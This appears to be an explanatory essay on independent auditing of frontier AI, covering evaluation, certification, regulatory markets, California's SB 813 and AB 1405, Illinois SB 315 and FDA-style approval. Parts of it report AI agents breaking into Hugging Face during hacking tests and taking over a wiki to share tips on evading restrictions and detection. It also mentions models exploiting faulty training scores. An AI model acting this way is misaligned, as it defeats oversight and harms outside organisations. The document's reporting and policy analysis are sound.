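# Independent review of AI safety, and the choice between auditing AI models and building trustworthy ones

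## What independent review of AI means, and how the idea arose

Independent review of AI is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by people who do not work for that company. The case for it starts from a conflict of interest. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, earn money by releasing those models and also decide whether they are too dangerous to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares this to companies checking their own homework, and points out that food supply chains, consumer products and corporate accounts face stricter outside scrutiny than AI systems do.

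Others think that outside inspection of a finished model comes late, and that money and talent would do more good in training methods and research that make models trustworthy from the start. This view does not depend on trusting the companies.

Comparing the two views requires knowing what reviewers do, but the terms for their work are inconsistent. Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes evaluators as professionals who audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying together as "third-party assessment". The distinctions matter because a company can pass one kind of check when nobody has attempted another.

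### One claim, four activities

Suppose a company announces that its new model refuses to help anyone build a weapon.

An evaluator tests an AI model, for example by writing five hundred requests for help with nerve agents, pathogens or bombs and counting the refusals. Some requests might be blunt, while others are presented as fiction or split into innocent-looking pieces. She might also ask for a version without the safeguards, because refusals do not show how much the model could tell a weapon-maker if they failed. All of this is evaluation, which Brundage and colleagues define broadly as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that operate them. The company can do it as well as an outsider can. The test might find 490 refusals in 500, but it cannot establish whether 490 is enough. Five hundred requests also do not cover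 everything a determined person might type, and the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it remains notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend.

Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as a refusal and how many are enough, which is called standard-setting. A standard for the weapons claim might require the model to refuse 99 in 100 requests from a secret list, withstand a week of attack by specialists, and be monitored for misuse after release. A developer can write such rules for itself in a safety protocol, a written set of tests, safeguards and decision rules that it must follow when it trains or releases a model. OpenAI (2023) published an early example that December, its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company plans to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. A legislature or an industry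 body can also write the rules. Auditors can check compliance with any of these, but the check is useless if the rules have no substance. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release. An auditor could quickly confirm that claim without making anyone safer.

An audit is a structured check by a party outside the company, against a standard, using information that the public cannot see. The auditor starts from the claim and the company's files. She asks whether customers get the same version of the model that the company tested, whether anyone left out the runs in which the model gave in, and who had the power to stop the release. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of source for an audit, from the model's weights to board minutes and casual conversations with staff. Part of the work is verification, which they use to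 mean confirming whether one particular claim is true. The auditor may also use evaluation, for example by rerunning the evaluator's five hundred requests. How much a reader should trust her findings depends on how much she saw for herself and how much she took on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades for this, the AI Assurance Levels AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the top grade, she could rule out that the company had deceived her on anything that matters.

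Certification comes last, when an authorized body formally states that the model or the company meets the standard. This helps those who will never read the audit, such as a hospital buying software, an insurer or a ministry. But models keep changing, and a further round of training or a new tool could make a model stop refusing harmful requests a week after it is certified. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest "live" certification, valid only as long as the facts behind it hold. For now, a certifier would have little to certify against. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

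Even together, these four activities do not oblige anyone to act. If an auditor finds the weapons claim false, the company may still release the model. Brundage and colleagues hold that safety requires standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them; audits mainly supply the evidence. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for frontier developers, would attach a consequence to failed evaluations. In one version, a single auditor evaluates several developers' models, and the developers agree that all of them will pause if any model fails. In another, the law requires developers to run the tests themselves and to stop when they find dangerous capabilities.

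### How a model is made, and who can step in where

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, a network predicts the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, and the developer slightly adjusts its weights, which are billions of numbers, after each guess. Later training turns this text predictor into a product. A slide deck on the U.S. Department of Energy's website (2023) lists the main techniques of the time: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training favours the kind they prefer; fine-tuning for particular customers; and red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its faults. Developers have since added reasoning training, in which pretrained models learn to form their own chains of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that in mid-2023 his team saw the first results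 that convinced them they could scale up this training. Much of the newer training takes place in environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic score, and a model can learn to exploit a faulty score as readily as it learns to do the task. At release, the developer adds usage policies, monitoring and a system card, which reports what the model can do and where it fails.

A builder can act at each of these stages. In the weapons example, she could leave papers on pathogens out of the pretraining text, reward refusals in later training, or repair the environments that reward cheating. She could also choose a different model structure that people can understand. A model is "trustworthy by design" if its training or structure makes it safe or understandable without later repair.

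In principle, an outsider could review a model at the same stages, by assessing the plan before training, examining checkpoints (saved snapshots of the weights) during training, testing the finished model before release, and reading logs and incident reports afterwards. In practice, most outsiders get access late and see little. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators have only black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings, but companies grant it sparingly because the weights are their most valuable property. Anyone can inspect a fully open model, because its developer publishes the weights, training data, code and training records.

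### OpenAI's promise and the open letter

AI companies helped put outside review on the agenda. In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which described how it planned to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI called it important that efforts like its own submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and said it would give details later that year. It was more tentative about review before training, saying only that "at some point, it may be important". It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

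In the same statement, OpenAI also discussed building trustworthy models. It said that it was working towards more "aligned and steerable" models and would need new techniques as they grew more powerful. It called discussing safety and capability separately a false dichotomy, since its best safety work had come from its most capable models. OpenAI sells capable models, so it has a commercial interest in this view, though the view may still be true.

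Sceptics questioned the timing. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil praising environmentalists and promising to do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison applies most strongly to the sentence about training, because OpenAI would itself decide when "some point" had arrived.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, quoted that sentence in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, and replied, "We agree. That point is now." The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune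 (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, and the Institute's own count later passed 31,000.

Most of the attention went to the pause, but the signatories also said how developers should use the time. Laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols together, and "independent outside experts" were to audit and oversee them. The signatories separately asked for research and development to shift towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust, aligned and trustworthy. They made both kinds of request to governments too, asking for "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem" and public money for technical safety research.

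The letter contains both sides of the later dispute, and its authors saw no conflict between them. There might have been little conflict during a pause, because engineers who were not training the next model would have had time both to write protocols and to improve the current one. But the laboratories did not pause, so the two requests compete for the same people and budgets. The signatories did not say which should come first. They also did not say who the outside experts, whom Fortune called "unnamed", would be, who would appoint them or who would pay.

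The letter also asked that systems following the protocols be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. No auditor could have delivered that in 2023. Nearly three years later Brundage and colleagues, who advocate auditing, judged that the two highest of their four assurance levels were not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. In the spring of 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, petitioned instead for publicly funded training in the open.

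### Why demand rose in 2026

Support for outside testing was already broad before anything went badly wrong. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in the spring of 2026, about three in four Californians said government should require tests of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, had also come to support mandatory testing. In an essay reported by The Decoder, he argued that the transparency laws his company had backed were no longer enough. He wanted qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency to have the power to block any model that failed.

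Then AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked real organisations. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models and data. Researchers later found an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board for tips on evading restrictions and detection.

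The wiki case is a stronger argument for independent review than the Hugging Face attack, though the attack was more alarming. The company that knew about the wiki had not told the public, and an outsider with the right to read incident reports and publish could have done so. The attacks on business and government sites are more awkward for supporters of independent review, because more testing does not protect against accidents that start during a test. Jefferson Public Radio notes that these attacks happened while the agents were being tested for their ability to hack.

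These events also offer evidence for building trustworthy models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted similar, less serious incidents had occurred at Anthropic, partly because broken training environments were imperfectly filtered out. Such a fault arises in later training, where a builder with more time or better tools might have caught it before any auditor had a model to examine.

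In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that the industry must slow down. He also made one promise that depended on nobody else, which was that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access and let them publish without its editorial control. In a post that The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reproduces, he gave them three tasks: verifying that the company follows its safety measures, reporting on incidents, and assessing models' alignment during training. The last task would let outsiders examine models well before they are finished. His reason was one that critics of self-assessment had long given. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand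 His Models*.

According to Ball, Amodei still considers the 2023 letter premature because the models of that time could neither act as coherent agents nor deceive anyone, and he likens studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he had come close to the signatories' view on the need for outsiders. Soon afterwards, the heads of other leading companies committed to third-party evaluation, and nearly thirty countries backed a joint statement calling for it. CNA reported that by mid-October six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR had desks at Anthropic.

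The wide agreement on independent review leaves open who should do it. The candidates are state-licensed private firms, government bodies that test or approve models themselves, and auditors who work inside the companies with extensive access. They differ in what they can see, who pays them and what they can do when they find a problem.

The other open question is whether additional money should go to reviewing AI models or to building trustworthy ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats the two together. He writes that whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully people train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. Most people would want both auditors and safety research, but a foundation with a fixed grant to give, or an engineer choosing a job, has to pick one.

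## The case for private verifiers licensed by the state

Private firms could review AI models under a government licence and compete with one another for the work. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have argued for this since December 2019. They sketched the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and made a fuller case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which a law journal published in its final form in 2026. In September 2026 California wrote part of the scheme into law, but left out both the duty to hire a reviewer and the legal protection that an earlier draft had offered to companies that hired one.

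### Why not leave it to officials or to industry

Hadfield and Clark start from a weakness in ordinary regulation, where officials write a rule and punish whoever breaks it. To write a rule for AI, officials have to turn a word such as "unbiased" or "robust" into something an engineer can measure, but so far they have not. Hadfield and Clark call this gap the technical deficit. European law, for example, requires some developers to assess systemic risks to public health and safety, but does not specify how to measure those risks or how much risk is acceptable.

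Most governments hope that standards bodies will supply the missing detail, as they have for earlier technologies. One such body, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a private non-profit that links national standards bodies. Its standard for managing AI requires a business to set objectives such as fairness, assess the effects of its systems, and keep records, but the business still decides what counts as fair.

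A more exact standard would not satisfy Hadfield and Clark either, because of what they call the democratic deficit. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards, and outsiders have to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts with anyone. They accept private standards where everyone wants the same thing, such as those that the Franklin Institute, a private body, drew up in 1836 for the steam boilers that sometimes exploded on riverboats. Discrimination in hiring is different, because people disagree about what it is, and the judges, juries and regulators who decide such cases ultimately answer to the public.

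The catastrophes that dominated the debate in 2026 look more like the boilers than like hiring, because nobody wants a model that helps to build a nerve agent. But people can still disagree about how small the chance of that must be, and how long a developer should delay a useful product to reduce it. So some public choice remains, though it is narrower than in the case of bias.

### How a regulatory market works

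In a regulatory market, the government decides what regulation must achieve, and licensed private regulators work out how to achieve it. For a bank that uses AI to approve payments, the government could limit the share of fraudulent payments that the system lets through. Where nobody can name a sensible number, the government can set a principle instead, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for driverless cars.

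A firm or non-profit that wants to regulate banks then applies for a licence and must show that its methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several of these regulators and requires every bank to choose one and buy its services.

The regulator now does much of what a public agency would otherwise do. It writes requirements, monitors whether the bank meets them, and penalises violations. It can also invent tools to do this. Hadfield and Clark suggest, for example, that a regulator might build machine-learning software and require its banks to let that software automatically sample their transactions and the performance of their AI systems.

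The government audits the regulators against the outcome it set. If too many fraudulent payments keep passing through the banks a regulator oversees, that regulator has failed, even if its paperwork is perfect, and it can lose its licence. The government also makes rules to keep the regulators honest and competing with one another.

One private regulator could hold licences in many countries. Governments that wanted the same outcomes could agree to recognise one another's tests, and a government that wanted something different could ask for it, perhaps at a higher price. Hadfield and Clark hope this would avoid a long search for worldwide agreement on details.

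These private regulators have more power than an auditor because they make rules and impose penalties. The American bills take the ideas of licensing and competition from Hadfield and Clark, but the private bodies in the bills, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), mostly lack those powers.

### Why its supporters expect it to keep up

Laboratories move faster than legislatures, which lawyers call the pacing problem. This is a serious problem for fixed rules. Suppose a statute required a model to refuse 99% of the requests on a list of questions about weapons. If developers then released agents that could break into computer systems, a model could pass the test and still be dangerous in a way the drafters never considered. The legislature would have to amend the statute while developers were already training the next generation of models.

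In a regulatory market, the statute would name only the outcome, for instance that a model must not give meaningful help to people planning mass harm. That requirement would still apply if the technology changed, and the private regulator could replace its tests whenever they stopped working, without asking a legislature. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, made a similar argument for California's bill, warning that technical requirements written into statute could be obsolete before anyone implements them.

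The other part of the argument is that private firms have a financial reason to invest in cheaper or better ways to inspect models, since they can sell these to every developer that needs a regulator. Hadfield and Clark think the necessary tools are unlikely to come from the public sector. Developers already pay for some of them, including red teaming and training on human ratings. In a regulatory market, part of that work would move to independent firms, which would depend on the government for their licences and on developers for their sales.

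The scheme is weakest where a regulator's results are hard to measure. A government can count fraudulent payments and compare one regulator's banks with another's, but engineered pandemics are too rare for such a comparison. If a regulator's clients have caused no catastrophe in five years, the regulator may be excellent or just lucky. Officials would have to judge its methods instead of its results, and they lack the technical knowledge to do so, which is why they brought in private regulators in the first place. Judging a handful of licensed firms would still be less work than inspecting every model. But the scheme is less attractive for the gravest risks, and Hadfield and Clark themselves do not expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances.

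### SB 813 in 2025: a certificate that counted in court

In 2025 California legislators replaced the text of SB 813, a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records, with a plan for certifying AI (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's attorney general would designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. Each applicant would have to submit a plan for limiting dangers including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, malign persuasion, and models that act on their own or escape a company's control. A designated body would also withdraw certificates from models that did not meet its requirements.

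Certification was voluntary, and the bill offered protection in court as a reward for it. Suppose a certified medical application recommended a dangerous dose and the injured patient sued. Under the first version of the bill, certification was an affirmative defence, so the developer could defeat the claim by proving that the application was certified when the injury happened. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, which the court would accept unless the patient proved otherwise.

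The argument for rewarding certification with protection from lawsuits is that a voluntary scheme needs developers to take part. Certification costs money and may delay a release, so a developer will want something in return, and this protection is very valuable to a company whose product millions of people use. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, praised it for combining "legal risk mitigation" with "business incentive alignment".

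But a developer gets the same protection from a lenient certifier as from a strict one, and gets it sooner and more cheaply. The protection therefore makes it more profitable to look for a lenient certifier. If the certifier makes a mistake, the patient bears part of the loss, despite having no say in which certifier was chosen.

The protection was gone from the bill by January 2026. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) does not explain why, but its list of opponents offers a clue. The list included the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies, and the Children's Advocacy Institute, as well as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association. By July the Consumer Attorneys were no longer registered as opponents. This is consistent with the protection having been removed as a concession to them, but does not prove it.

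Without the reward, companies had little reason to take part, and TechNet now complained that the bill lacked clear incentives.

### The 2026 drafts: a commission to set standards

The January draft moved the job of choosing verifiers from the attorney general to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. It renamed the private bodies independent verification organisations and let them keep their power to certify and decertify models. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

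The bill had changed again by the time the lower house took it up in the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a commission of seven, including representatives of a large and a small AI business, an academic expert on AI safety, and members representing civil society and workers. The commission would write a minimum compliance standard for judging whether a system met California law, and an advanced safety standard for judging whether it went substantially further. Only IVOs, which the committee's staff called "effectively super-auditors", would specialise in applying the advanced standard. The state would have set public standards for AI models, as Hadfield and Clark want, but companies would still have been free to ignore the verifiers.

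Business groups criticised the commission. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge tests for hospitals, banks, power grids and laboratories. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the usual procedure for making regulations, with public comment and court review, or whether its standards would have the force of law without it. TechNet pointed to a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and feared that a company might face several sets of "best practices" that no single system could satisfy.

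The Chamber's point about expertise is fair, but it is a stronger objection to the commission's design than to public standards. To address it, the committee's staff suggested either building the commission more fully into an existing agency or letting working groups of specialists draft the standards. The legislature ultimately chose an existing agency and working groups instead of a commission.

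### What Newsom signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, presents it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading, because SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California.

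The law instead requires a state department, the Government Operations Agency, to decide who may call itself an IVO. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its criteria, the application form, and the procedure for suspending or removing a verifier. Applicants must show that they have competent staff and set out the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies.

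The enacted law dropped much else along with the commission. The state will write criteria for verifiers, but it no longer has to write two tiers of safety standards for models, and the law doesn't provide for IVOs to certify or decertify a model. Under the July draft, the commission would have considered whether an IVO could verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there. Under the final criteria, an IVO only has to be able to assess risks and identify the measures and methods behind its assessment. An early draft would have had verifiers report each year on whether existing safeguards were adequate. Under the enacted law, they report on their own methods, governance and funding instead.

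One of the summer drafts also defined an IVO as a body with no financial dependence on the company it assesses. The final text still bars operational and management dependence, but it allows the company to pay its assessor "at reasonable market rates", so long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. A strict ban on financial dependence might have left verifiers with no customers, since the companies that need assessment are the obvious ones to pay for it. But allowing payment brings back the pressure on verifiers to please the companies they assess, which the ban would have removed.

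A weaker version of the 2025 legal protection remains. When somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This clause first appeared in the July amendments. In the example of the dangerous dose, the court could hear about the audit, and the patient's lawyer could ask how thoroughly the auditor had looked. A careless audit would therefore help the developer less than a thorough one. The clause encourages thorough audits better than the original certificate did, but it offers developers much less protection, and nobody yet knows whether it will persuade companies to pay for audits.

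California has therefore set up only the licensing part of a regulatory market. The state has not defined the outcomes that verifiers must achieve for AI models, and it does not require the companies to hire a verifier.

### The register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It covers a larger group, the auditors who check whether a company's internal controls meet state law requirements. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). IVO status is an optional further credential.

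To register, an auditor must state which laws it audits against, its certifications, its services, and the recognised auditing standards its procedures follow. The law bars it from taking a job where a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and from reviewing its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

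These rules would exclude impostors and deter some obvious conflicts of interest. They would be less useful for the kind of testing that is central to the debate over frontier models. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help somebody culture a pathogen is not obviously auditing internal controls that state law requires, so the register may not cover it.

California's legislators tried to require AI audits before they turned to licensing auditors. SB 53, a transparency bill for frontier developers, once required independent audits from 2030, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that its backers dropped the requirement in response to opposition. Bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots lost similar provisions. Industry groups objecting to AB 1405 described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures and nobody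 to discipline auditors who misbehave. The committee's staff concluded in July 2026 that the main obstacle was a lack of rules for who may audit and how, more than a lack of interest in auditing. The register and the IVO criteria address that objection. However, they do not create demand, and few people will train as auditors if no one is required to hire them.

### The November recommendations

Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up their implementation. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. The order followed the summer's attacks by AI agents on outside organisations. In it, Newsom also asked for recommendations on measures he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch"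 for dangerous models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report released on 18 November, would supply most of what SB 813 left out. The Governor of California's office says in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The report resembles Hadfield's market much more closely than SB 813 does, which is unsurprising because she was one of the four outside experts who advised on it.

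CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. The state should also "consider" assigning auditors to companies itself, rather than letting the companies hire them. A surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, instead of the current 15 days, and officials could order the emergency shutdown of a model whose developer refused to contain it.

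None of this is law. The wording on assigning auditors is weaker than the rest, since the state would only consider the change. Legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December, and Newsom is about to leave office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised in his response to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the sentence CalMatters quotes does not mention licensed auditors.

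### Illinois and Washington

Illinois went further than California by requiring audits. Its SB 315 applies to companies that develop large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has complied with the law. According to a summary by the Assembly committee's staff, the auditor's report must cover material departures from the law's requirements, the company's internal controls, and any conflicts of interest among the auditors, among other things. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can see the report, and the company must publish a high-level summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The legislature had passed it but the governor had not yet signed it when the staff wrote in July. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published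 in October by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, lists Illinois among three states that have enacted laws on frontier AI.

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company keeps its promises. The developer writes much of its own framework, and the auditor looks at whether it followed that framework and the rest of the statute. The auditor works to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which suits accountancy better than AI. A company with a weak framework could pass every year by following it. Hadfield and Clark would object that the government has again let the industry decide how much safety is enough.

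New York is the third state on AEI's list, and AEI describes all three states' legislation as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group that supported SB 813 expects future AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms, investigating whether companies follow the law and their own safety protocols. That is close to the Illinois model but quite different from a regulatory market, where private firms would compete to invent the tests.

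The closest federal proposal to that market is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and records. The IVO would check compliance and also judge whether the company's safety framework was adequate. The Illinois audit, as the committee's staff describe it, does not clearly cover adequacy. The Center would review the results and could refer a case to the Attorney General or suspend an IVO that broke the rules.

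A discussion draft is open to comment and has no legal force. When California published its report in mid-November, Newsom was still presenting the state's work as a substitute for missing federal rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has since won a seat in Congress and promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

| Measure | Who must undergo review | Reviewer | Standard | Consequence | Standing in November 2026 |
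|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Designated IVOs; registered auditors for checks on compliance with state law | IVOs propose their own methods; registered auditors check controls required by state law | Courts may weigh an audit as evidence | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| California's November report | AI companies, at every stage from training to deployment | Licensed IVOs, perhaps assigned by the state | Baseline standards set by the state | Separate emergency power to shut down models | Recommendations only |
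| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers with revenue above $500 million, every year | Independent third party | The statute, including the developer's own framework | Report open to state officials, with a public summary | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers, twice a year | IVO with a federal licence | The Act, and the adequacy of the developer's framework | Possible referral to the Attorney General | Discussion draft |

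### Would verifiers win clients by being lenient?

A developer with a launch date wants a quick assessment that finds no faults. If one verifier usually takes six weeks and finds faults, while another takes one week and seldom finds any, the developer has reason to prefer the second. The strict firm would then lose business until it lowered its standards or closed, so competition that was meant to improve the tests would make them easier.

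The danger is greater in frontier AI than in banking. A regulator that oversees a thousand banks can risk offending one, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a verifier that loses one as a client may lose much of its income. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep the laboratories willing to work with them. A verifier can depend on a laboratory even if it charges no fee. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI had provided for free.

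Hadfield and Clark's scheme is designed to stop private regulators from competing for clients by being lenient. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, they say that the government sets how far regulators must achieve public goals, and the regulators compete on other things, such as the cost and convenience of meeting those targets. A regulator that attracts clients by letting more fraud through will miss its target and can lose its licence. This is a good answer for fraud, because officials can see the missed target, but they usually can't when the target concerns rare catastrophes. A lenient verifier and a strict one may have identical records until a catastrophe happens, and revoking the licence then is too late to prevent it.

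Withdrawal of the licence then depends on officials noticing bad conduct. SB 813 directs the agency to consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and failures to follow appropriate standards. A verifier could avoid all of these and still use an undemanding test, as long as it carried the test out faithfully and documented it well. The agency could try to remove the verifier on the broader ground that its conduct calls its competence into question, but it would need to know what a demanding test looks like and to see the audits. California's IVOs must send the state yearly summaries of their methods, but they need not send their findings about particular models. The federal draft is stronger here, because the Center would receive the results of each audit and could notice a verifier that never found anything wrong.

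The threat also has to be believable. If California licensed only two or three verifiers and required every developer to use one, officials might hesitate to remove a bad verifier because there might be nobody left to do its work. To license strictly, the state therefore needs enough spare verifiers to replace any it removes, but few are available at present.

If a public standard sets how often a model may give in to requests about weapons, a verifier cannot attract clients by accepting a higher rate. But it can still test less thoroughly, for example by sending simple requests when a determined attacker would spend a week finding a way around the safeguards. A standard can require a minimum effort, and it lets a second verifier repeat the tests and compare results. But if the state specifies every prompt and method, it recreates the fixed rule that the market was meant to replace. The state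 should instead set the required outcome and the minimum testing effort, and let verifiers compete to test better. The November report's baseline standards could do this, but SB 813 does not, because it sets no standard for models.

A direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their verifiers. If a public body assigned the work, a verifier would gain nothing by pleasing the company it examined, and the public body could send more work to the verifiers that found the most serious faults. Verifiers would still compete, but for the state's approval. Unlike in Hadfield and Clark's original market, developers could no longer reward a verifier for being cheap or fast, and officials may be slow to recognise a better method. In its policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic takes a milder approach, asking governments to explore licences for evaluators and to provide public or pooled funding,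 so that no evaluator depends financially on a single developer.

For catastrophic risks, assignment by the state looks worth that loss, because the threat of losing a licence works best where failures are frequent enough to be counted. The AI failures that matter most may happen only once.

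## The case for government bodies that test or approve models themselves

If a state has to license private verifiers, assign them to companies and judge their work, it could test the models itself instead. A public body needs no fee from the company it examines, so it loses no income by finding a fault. A legislature can also give it powers that no contractor has, such as making a company hand over a model or keeping the model off the market. If the public body lets a dangerous model through, voters can remove the politicians in charge.

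So far the European Union has the legal power to test models but few people to do it. Britain and the United States have experienced testers who need the companies' consent. None of the three requires developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release, as drug makers must.

### What changes when the developer must prove safety

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a US federal agency that would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drugs. Developers would have to satisfy the agency that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had taken adequate measures against misuse. The agency would sort algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain and concentrate on the hardest, so most software would escape scrutiny.

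Tutt wrote before chatbots arrived and had self-driving cars, share trading and hiring software in mind, but his reasons apply well to later models. Buyers cannot judge an opaque product for themselves. Courts struggle to trace a harm to a responsible person when one company wrote the code, another supplied the training data and a third modified the result. Some failures would be so grave that compensation would be a poor remedy.

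His main evidence is the history of the FDA. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer mixed an antibacterial drug with diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting antifreeze, and sold it without testing it for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and the next year Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use abroad. The FDA held up the application for a year because the company's claims did not match the results of even cursory animal trials. During that year it emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide were born with them, but only a handful in the United States.

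The FDA delayed approval of thalidomide before it knew that the drug caused birth defects. The manufacturer had to prove the drug was safe, so officials only had to find its evidence inadequate. If officials had needed to prove harm before they could stop a sale, the drug would have reached American pharmacies.

The same change would matter for AI. Suppose a developer's tests leave it unclear whether a new model could help someone culture a pathogen. Without an approval rule, the developer can release the model and see what happens. An approval rule would require it to settle the question first, giving it a reason to pay for better tests, open its files and build a model whose behaviour is easier to demonstrate. Tutt hoped a federal standard would push companies to make their algorithms explainable from the outset, so approval could encourage trustworthy design as well as inspection.

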